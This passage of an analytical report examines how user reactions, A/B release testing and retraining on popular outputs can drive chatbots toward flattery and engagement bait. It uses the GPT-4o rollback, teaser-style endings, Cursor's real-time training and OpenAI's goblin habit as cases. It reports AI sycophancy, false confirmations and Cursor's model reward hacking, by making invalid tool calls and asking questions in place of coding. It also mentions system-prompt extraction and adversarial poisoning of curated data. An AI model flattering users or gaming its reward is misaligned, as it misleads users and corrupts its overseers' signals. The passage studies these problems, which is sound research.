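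Yet people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 percent more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions.

This preference is strong enough to affect selection. The reported margin of error for the live chat implies that an agreeing conversation would get a higher quality rating than a critical one about 59 percent of the time. If half of a chatbot's replies took the user's side and a company kept the highest-rated of every five, about 60 percent of those kept would take the user's side after a single round.

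One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Agreement affected how right people felt, how they rated the reply's quality and whether they wanted to return, but tone had no significant effect on any of these. Training on quality ratings may therefore select for agreement, even if training on heart reactions mostly selects for warmth.

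The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the preference came from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. They also measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

### Adding a default chatbot

Lee describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in October 2026, in which 438 people chose a relationship problem, romantic or otherwise, that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

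People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

The last result supports the concern that ordinary chatbots already lean toward agreement. However, if the groups were equal in size, each had about 146 people, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation. The default chatbot may therefore have been somewhat less agreeable than the validating one. Each participant had only one conversation, and Hall and Hart did not test whether those who felt they had learned more made better decisions.

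Neither experiment shows that user reactions originally made chatbots agreeable. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably contributed, and OpenAI named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings as one cause of the flattery in its GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues caution that models may also learn sycophancy from their pretraining text.

### Why users reward agreement

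People like to think of themselves as fair and decent, and a chatbot that agrees with them supports that view without asking them to change. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people judged algorithms as fairer and more trustworthy after getting a favourable result. So a user who is told "you did nothing wrong" may like the answer and take it as a sign of the chatbot's good judgment.

Users can miss the bias even when they know chatbots flatter people. According to Stanford University (2026), participants in Cheng and colleagues' research judged the agreeing and critical chatbots equally objective. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes other experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people mistake agreement for impartial advice, they have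 little reason to give it a thumbs-down.

Users may also give feedback before they know the effects of a reply. A user rates the reply within seconds, but may not discover for weeks that the advice damaged a friendship. The friend is also harmed and has no way to rate the conversation. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the booking chatbot, which can earn approval for a false confirmation because the user does not yet know that there is no ticket.

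A chatbot is often right to agree with a user, and sometimes a person needs comfort. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly because of the validation, but their views became more extreme and certain mainly because the chatbots presented only one side of the facts. This suggests that a chatbot could comfort users by acknowledging their feelings while still giving both sides, though users might not reward it as much.

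People's opinions of a chatbot also don't always predict what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) asked participants to make a real decision about donating to charity after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may be easier to influence when a chatbot defends their own behaviour than when it advises them about charity.

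### Who prefers or benefits from disagreement?

TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes some users who enjoy flattery and others who find it fake or annoying and set their chatbots to be more direct. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that reaction data can miss users' dislike of flattery. Someone who changes a setting or stops using the chatbot may never press thumbs-down, while someone who enjoys compliments may leave a heart every day.

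Disagreement can also help people who don't enjoy it. In the experiments PsyPost describes, talking to disagreeable chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain. Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* discusses a study by Hruschka and Appel in which chatbots built to challenge users constructively reduced political polarization.

People may even be more open to disagreement from a chatbot than from another person. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model argued against each participant's view on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. This could help a chatbot either correct false beliefs or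 spread them.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial planned for May 2026 by researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po, was designed to help show whether people still reward agreement once they know it is wrong. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions, see an AI response to 30 of them, and bet on whether each response is correct before rating it. The trial varies when they learn the right answers. If ratings of agreeable but wrong responses fall once people know the answer, a company could get better feedback on factual questions by asking for it later. That would be harder for advice about a quarrel, where there may be no right answer to reveal.

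## Can release testing select for flattery without anyone intending it?

Release testing can favour a flattering model even when the company's own rules discourage flattery. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it despite some of its own testers' doubts. The flattery probably came from training, and the release test did not stop it.

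### What changed in training

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the model to flatter users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better decisions about what to remember, and a model that was "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

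OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

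Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points in the flattering reply's favour. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 points after one change and by 0.2 after two, but after all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2 and training begins to favour it. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

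OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, like the one Baidu's researchers ran on their headline rewards, so it can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed.

The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the fix. The earlier version included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and match their "vibe". But the two prompts don't show whether that instruction was new in April or had been there for months. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training and its system prompts.

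OpenAI may also have relied on users' preferences for much longer. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a *Wall Street Journal* article that draws on unnamed people who worked on GPT-4o. They said OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. If this is right, OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a system that already leaned toward what users liked.

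### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on testing by its own experts and an A/B test on a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no scores for it to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the update because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

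The A/B test was a poor check on the update's training because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI lists these ratings among its A/B test metrics, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test can reveal a mistake in the training reward only if it measures something the reward left out. If training taught the model to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval would tend to score the flattery as an improvement.

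The decision to train on the thumbs signal was also separate from the decision to release the model. OpenAI could have trained the same model and not released it, if it had given more weight to its testers' doubts. It could also have left out the thumbs signal and still released a different flattering model, because its tests had no way to penalize flattery.

### What employees said about HH

The *New York Times* later reconstructed the same decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. When it tested those on users, one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out.

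| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| From early 2023, OpenAI tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on the record |
| Test users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of that team |
| That team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
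| OpenAI put the test results ahead of its testers' doubts | The reporters, and OpenAI's own account |
| Training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked | The reporters, without a named source; OpenAI's account is similar but more cautious |

OpenAI's account confirms that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim about the Slack channel. OpenAI said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before the release, even though no one intended the flattery.

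The claim that return rates helped HH win rests on what the four employees said. In its account, OpenAI mentions only "usage patterns", which could include return visits. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong did tell the *Times* that the company pays attention to whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

People may also return because they have become dependent. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But either way, their use would raise the return rate and make the product look more successful. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its tests were unlikely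 to detect such harm.

### Release tests as an optimizer

In late 2025 the researcher Daniel Paleka argued that a company can end up optimizing its models for retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, just by testing each update before release. A change to a model usually has side effects. Editing one line of a system prompt to fix a rare problem, for example, alters how the model handles every message. The company tests each change on some users and releases it only if metrics improve. Over many updates, this process tends to keep side effects that bring people back and remove those that drive them away.

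Paleka compared this to evolution, with updates as mutations and the A/B test as natural selection. A model can get users to return by becoming more helpful, but that is difficult. He listed easier ways, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, suggesting another question after a complete answer, or hiding gaps in its knowledge. A model might also encourage emotional attachment, or recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free.

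The argument depends on test results deciding which updates are released, and by OpenAI's own account they did for HH. An August 2024 entry in the release notes fits Paleka's description even more closely, because OpenAI had selected traits it couldn't fully describe. The company announced a GPT-4o update because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer it, and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the replies differed.

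But other checks also stop updates. HH reached users only after passing evaluations of intelligence and safety. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deployment because its monitoring software had detected more content flags. Such checks prevent some harmful changes, but a trait that none of them measures can still go undetected.

Paleka also assumed that retention is the main metric, though he presented this only as likely. The four employees' account of HH supports him for one release, but it doesn't show how much return visits counted compared with users' stated preferences, or whether other companies use the same measure.

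Evolution also requires inheritance: selection in April can affect the model released in June only if something carries over between updates. OpenAI runs new post-training for every major update, but engineers can reuse the data, reward signals and settings that worked before.

The rollback shows that flattery can also persist because it comes with improvements the company wants, even if nobody believes the flattery itself is useful. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

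### How fast could this process work?

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of updates. Suppose each proposed update changes retention and flattery by random amounts, with both changes normally distributed around zero and correlation ρ between them. If the company releases only the updates that raise retention, then

average change in flattery per proposed update = ρ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40ρ,

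measured in standard deviations of the change that a typical update makes. The rejected updates count as zero.

With a correlation of 0.3, flattery rises on average by 0.12 standard deviations per proposal. After five proposals the expected rise is 0.6, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 1.6 in either direction, so nobody could reliably detect the effect of selection. After 100 proposals the expected rise is 12, and chance variation is about 7. If flattery annoys most users and the correlation is negative, the same procedure makes the model less flattering.

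Paleka counted five announced updates that affected his use of ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many of those changes probably had nothing to do with how a model writes. The calculation also assumes perfect measurement and the same correlation throughout, so it shows the role of repetition better than it predicts how a real product will change.

### One bit against millions of reactions

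Paleka conceded that release tests are weak optimizers, because each decision carries only about one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. He did not think they had played a major role in shaping models so far.

A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information. If a company approves nine out of ten updates, each decision carries only 0.47 bits on average, because the outcome is usually predictable. Choosing one of five finalists, as OpenAI may have done with HH, can carry up to 2.3 bits.

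Training uses far more information than a release decision, which can only accept or reject the whole model. If OpenAI trained on a million comparisons in a day and each carried only a hundredth of a bit, the total would be 10,000 bits. This much feedback can teach a model which wording works for which users and on which subjects. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, for instance, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2 percent of users who rewarded it.

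But the number of bits in a decision doesn't measure its consequences. A single approval put HH into a product that 500 million people used each week. Training had also pushed the candidates toward what users liked before the A/B test selected for the same thing, so they were not random mutations.

The GPT-4o incident therefore fits Paleka's cautious conclusion better than his comparison with evolution. Training on reactions can explain how the model became so flattering within one update, and the release test explains why that version reached the public. Release testing would be a more likely cause of the flattery if a model had gradually become more flattering over dozens of releases.

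### When testing becomes frequent or automatic

Large companies can detect differences that no human tester would notice. Suppose 50 percent of users return the next day under one version and 50.1 percent under another. By the formula for click tests, detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 3.9 million users per version. The two groups together would make up less than 2 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. An expert tester could not find out why one extra person in a thousand came back.

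Automation makes it possible to test more candidates. Training a new model is expensive, but a language model can write 100 versions of a system prompt in minutes. If software tested them all and kept the winner, the choice could carry up to 6.6 bits instead of one. Weekly tests would still use only about 350 bits a year, far less than a day of training on reactions. But people would have less time to examine each change, and the warnings about HH came from people who had spent time talking to it.

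In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells software for running A/B tests and releasing features gradually. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), Statsig had already played a central role in how OpenAI shipped products. Raji, Statsig's founder, was to lead product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Paleka took the purchase as a hint that A/B testing would matter more.

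OpenAI said at the time that Statsig would continue to operate independently and serve its customers. But in May 2026, MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* reported that the analytics company Amplitude would take over Statsig's brand and customers, while the original team stayed at OpenAI. A competitor quoted in the article took this to mean that OpenAI had no interest in selling testing software to other businesses.

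According to an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, teams working on ChatGPT, Codex, advertising revenue and "model measurement" rely on Statsig to release new capabilities, measure their effects and undo changes. The advertisement describes the platform as becoming standard across the company. Statsig quotes Paul Ellwood of OpenAI, who credits the software with helping the company scale to "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users".

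With a plugin that OpenAI lists for Codex, product teams can type a request to create an experiment or change the share of users in it, instead of operating the testing software directly. In the examples given, a person still makes the request, so this is a step toward automated selection but not yet a system that invents, tests and releases changes on its own.

These sources support Paleka's expectation that testing would become more important at OpenAI. They don't say which metric decides whether OpenAI releases a new model or system prompt. They also don't say how many of the experiments involve the model's behaviour, and an experiment on the colour of a button, for example, doesn't select for flattery.

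Some evidence points to pressure to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 message in which Turley told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The *Journal* quotes a December memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Neither memo is a request for flattery, but both give product teams a reason to favour whatever keeps people coming back.

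### The teaser endings of March 2026

In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end like clickbait. The chatbot would answer a question, then hint at something else the user could learn by replying. This puts a curiosity gap at the end of a text instead of in its headline, and it seems well suited to getting the user to send another message. It also resembles one of the tricks on Paleka's list, so engagement testing was an obvious possible cause.

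OpenAI's release notes for March 16 announce an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The entry doesn't explain where the phrasing came from, or whether OpenAI reduced it by changing the model or its system prompt. Other entries are clearer about what changed. One from January 2026 is labeled a system prompt update, while ones from February and May announce a new version available both in ChatGPT and through the API, which lets outside programmers use the models.

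An independent check, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, tested the models without a system prompt. The question "How can I rake my yard?" had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website, but in this test several GPT-5 models produced none in 450 runs. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced none in 864 runs on a broader set of questions. An automated judge flagged three of those answers as bait, but a manual review cleared them.

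Finding no teasers in 450 runs is strong evidence that the models did not use them often. If the models had used a teaser 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 450 independent runs would be about 1 percent. The broader test provides weaker evidence about the model in OpenAI's note, because only 126 of its 864 runs used GPT-5.3. A true rate of up to about 2.4 percent would be compatible with finding none in 126 runs.

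The timing also suggests that the system prompt caused the teasers. They seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once and then disappear from all of them, and the yard question stopped producing them between March 16 and 17. One edit to shared instructions could do this more easily than retraining every model. But the start date is a guess from social media posts, which can make a gradual change look sudden once people start discussing it.

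Some of the runs may also have come too late to show whether training caused the teasers. The broader test includes GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on March 18, after the fix. If OpenAI had also changed the models, later runs would show no teasers even if training had originally caused them. A more decisive experiment would be to run one unchanged model with the old system prompt, the new one and none at all. If teasers appeared only with the old prompt, it must have triggered them.

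Even that result wouldn't completely rule out training as a cause. *Engagement Bait* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning left a latent tendency, which the prompt then brought out. The same test gives some reason to take this seriously, because without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71 percent of its replies, compared with 19 percent for GPT-5.3 and 6 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An offer of help is not a teaser, but a model that already tends to end with "If you want" may need little encouragement to add one. However, training on reactions doesn't always encourage such endings. Meta's chatbots asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions.

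Even if the system prompt caused the teasers, we still wouldn't know how OpenAI chose it. An engineer might have asked for helpful next steps and failed to foresee the result. Or OpenAI might have tested several prompts and kept the one that led people to send more messages. Either way, the teasers would appear with the prompt and not without it. The quick fix doesn't rule out testing, because OpenAI also withdrew HH within days even though HH had won its test. Only OpenAI's records could show which prompts it compared and which metric it used to choose one.

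## How does selected text get back into training?

Text selected by users' reactions can return to training by three routes. A company can train its model directly on those reactions, it can train a later model on its logs and its models' old outputs, or the selected text can go online and end up in someone else's training data. Companies have documented direct training and the reuse of outputs, though not always with clicks as the reward. The evidence for the web route is weaker, because researchers have measured how much machine-written text is online but nobody appears to have traced click-selected text into a later model's behaviour.

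### Cursor's five-hour loop

Baidu and Meta trained their models on collections of past reactions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, repeats the process while people use the product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor retrains Composer, the editor's coding model, on what users do with Composer's work. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward.

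Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company could release more than 30 versions in a week. Short cycles also mean that the training data come from nearly the same version that Cursor is training, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

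In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these changes. Both measures are closer to what users want than clicks are, because someone who keeps a piece of code has usually had a chance to run it. They are still proxies, since code with an unnoticed security flaw can stay in a project for months.

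They do report two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and the team at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. It edited code less and less often until the team noticed and changed the reward.

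Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation, because people who need working code object to failures that a benchmark might miss. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which annoy users, but less so for flattery, which they may enjoy. Cursor's account is good evidence that a company can run this loop and that repeated training can shift a model's behaviour in unwanted ways, but it concerns code, not headlines or advice.

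### How goblins spread through recycled answers

Companies can store user reactions for years before training on them. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI's GPT-4o update seemed to be the first to use thumbs ratings in training, since the company had collected them for a couple of years. Companies also train on their models' own answers, and OpenAI has described how one odd habit spread that way.

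OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. An optional style called Nerdy, which told the model to be playful and wise, produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

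The main cause was a reward that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The reward was not based on clicks, and OpenAI does not mention any other user reaction behind it. The case therefore shows how a rewarded trait can spread, but not that users' choices started the spread.

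OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Reusing this text in training could then spread the habit further, in the following steps.

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures.
2. The model mentions creatures more often in the answers it produces during training.
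3. OpenAI uses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
4. The next model mentions creatures even more readily.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks found that the models also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

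OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy style, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

This is strong evidence that a rewarded habit can outlast the feature that produced it. It is also an example of one model inheriting a habit from another, which Paleka's comparison with evolution requires. It is less clear how much the recycled answers contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without them. Goblins were also unusually easy to trace because engineers could search for the word, which they couldn't do for a habit like slightly overstating the news.

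### From the web to the next model

Developers were already using popularity to choose web text in 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI built WebText from the links in all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with a score of 3 or higher, then removed duplicates, Wikipedia and pages not in English. The company treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found a page interesting, whether it was educational or just funny.

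Readers' reactions helped decide what GPT-2 learned from. People had written nearly all of those pages, so this wasn't a feedback loop. The selection was also mild, since a score of 3 takes only a few votes and voters weren't comparing different versions of the same text. Applying the same rule to today's web would also collect machine-written pages that readers liked.

The clearest example of a dataset shaped by users' choices among a model's outputs involves images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns only from the pictures users chose.

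For text, the best evidence is about how much AI-generated writing is on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from public web crawls and corrected for errors in the software used to detect AI text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Since January 2025 that share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

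However, most of this AI text has probably never been through a click test. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites into tiers by how many important sites link to them, and found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the lowest tier but 11.6 percent in the highest. The two lowest tiers, which include a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant, accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text. Sites like these rarely have enough visitors to test five versions of a headline.

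To show that text selected by clicks shapes later models through the web, researchers would need to find text that won click tests in a later model's training data, then train that model with and without it. Developers also filter web text before training on it, which could remove sensational pages or, if they filter by popularity, favour them.

### From 20 percent to 99.6 percent in two rounds

Whichever route the selected text takes, its effect depends heavily on its share of the new training set. In the earlier example, choosing the most-clicked of five headlines raised the proportion of sensational headlines from 20 to 67 percent. If the operator retrains the model only on the selected headlines, it will write sensational headlines 67 percent of the time before any further selection. The chance that its next five candidates are all plain is then 0.33^5, or 0.4 percent, so 99.6 percent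 of the headlines selected in the second round will be sensational.

Reference data, meaning training data that did not pass through the selection loop, slow this down. Suppose they make up half of each training set and 20 percent of the reference headlines are sensational. If the model's current share is s, its share after retraining is

s′ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − s)^5].

The table compares the two cases.

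| Times retrained | Model's share, trained on winners only | Model's share with half reference data | Share readers see with half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 44% | 94% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 57% | 99% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 59% | 99% |

When half the training data is reference data, the share of sensational headlines in the model's writing settles near 59 percent. But if the site keeps choosing the most-clicked of five headlines, readers still see a sensational one 99 percent of the time, because reference data limit only what the model learns to write. An operator who checked only random samples of the model's writing would therefore underestimate how often readers see sensational headlines.

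These figures are based on the assumptions that a sensational headline always beats a plain one, that the model writes its five candidates independently, that retraining reproduces the proportions in the training set exactly, and that readers' tastes and the reference data don't change. Real selection is usually much weaker. With the slight advantage that negative words had at Upworthy, ten rounds of training only on winners would raise the negative share from 20 to about 61 percent. If half the training data were reference data, the share would level off at about 23 percent, so reference data limit the effect of a weak advantage far better than that of a strong one.

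### The retraining equation

Ferbach and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. A language model normally learns by making the texts in its training set as probable as possible. If it could do this perfectly, its output would have the same distribution as the training set:

p_new(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p(x) H(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the current model writes text x, p_ref(x) is the text's probability in the reference data, and η is the share of the training set that consists of winners. (Ferbach and colleagues write this share as λ/(1 + λ).) H is the curation operator, the factor by which selection multiplies a text's probability:

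H(x) = average of K e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + the sum of e^r for the K − 1 rivals].

K is the number of candidates, r(x) measures how much users like text x, and the average is over all sets of rivals the current model might write. The formula assumes users pick each candidate with probability proportional to e^r, which extends the formula in Baidu's reward model from two texts to any number.

If sensational headlines always win, as though their r were unlimited, H is 3.36 for a sensational headline and 0.41 for a plain one. Multiplying the original 20 percent by 3.36 gives 67 percent again.

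When the training set contains only winners, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r).

Change is therefore guaranteed as long as the texts differ in appeal, and the guaranteed gain is larger the more they differ. In the long run, only the texts with the highest r remain. If several texts tie, they keep their original proportions to one another, so some variety can remain.

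With very many candidates, each round simply multiplies a text's probability by e^r and rescales the total to 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as training the original model to maximize

average r − (1/t) × divergence from the original model.

This resembles the objective that Meta used for AdLlama, but with a penalty that weakens each round. After ten rounds it is a tenth as strong as after one. A developer who repeatedly trains on popular text can therefore end up optimizing for popularity without building a reward model or seeing any of the texts that weren't selected.

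### How much protection does reference data give?

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if reference data make up a large enough part of every training set, the model always stays within a fixed distance of them. The proof requires the share of winners to be below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates users choose from, so with five candidates it must be below 20 percent. The example with half reference data doesn't meet this condition, but it still settles.

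The operator can also choose what goes into the reference data. If the reference half contained no sensational headlines, the model's share of them would settle at about 48 percent instead of 59. Sensational headlines would eventually disappear only if reference data without them made up at least four-fifths of the training set.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing the cheapest reference data that should keep certain kinds of output from disappearing. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. The simulated users preferred airplanes, and the aim was to keep each of four other classes above 8 percent of the output.

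Balanced reference data achieved this at 80 percent of each training set, but not at 50 percent. Reference data almost entirely from the four protected classes achieved it at 33 percent. By the costs Wei and colleagues assigned to each class, that was about a third cheaper than the balanced set that worked. For a news site, the equivalent would be a smaller reference set with extra examples of careful, accurate headlines.

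### When the people choosing aren't typical

So far, everyone has chosen by the same preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's model learns the wrong lesson. If φ is the share of hostile choices, the average appeal of the output to genuine users changes for two reasons. The genuine choices raise it in proportion to

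(1 − φ) × variance of e^r,

and the hostile choices change it in proportion to

φ × covariance of e^r and e^r̃,

where r̃ is the score by which the hostile group chooses. If the two groups' scores tend to rise together, the covariance is positive and the model still improves for genuine users. If hostile users favour what genuine users dislike, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the genuine choices.

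In a test on CIFAR-10, simulated users ranked the ten image classes, with airplanes as their favorite, and each image received a score from 1 to 10 based on its class's rank. An even mix of the classes would average 5.5. After one round of selection using the users' true preferences, the average was 6.36. When an attacker reversed 20 percent of the recorded preferences, it was between 5.47 and 5.65, so most or all of the gain was lost. Over further rounds, carefully chosen reversals made the model produce mostly the least popular classes. Random reversals did less damage, and their effects varied widely between runs.

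Reference data can only pull a model toward the distribution of that data. Wei and Zhang found, for example, that adding real images brought each class back toward its share of the real data but did not restore what users preferred.

The same formula applies to selectors who have unusual tastes but aren't hostile. A site's most frequent clickers may be a small group, and if they like what most readers dislike, retraining on their choices can make the model worse for everyone else.

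Models can also learn from each other's output, especially through the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on real data, their own text and the other model's text. If both training sets contain enough real data, the two models settle into a stable state. But giving one model more text that people have selected does not always bring it closer to its users' preferences, because the change in its output also alters the other model, whose text then returns to the first and can push it away from those preferences. A newspaper's model could therefore pick up habits from text that another site's audience selected, even if the newspaper chose its own training headlines carefully.

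### When exposure changes what readers like

Wei and colleagues add another kind of feedback, in which people come to prefer what they see often. A list of numbers w describes how much users like each feature of an output, such as its topic or tone, and r is larger when the output's features match w. After each round of retraining, preferences shift toward the model's new output:

w_new = (1 − β) w + β × (average features of the new output).

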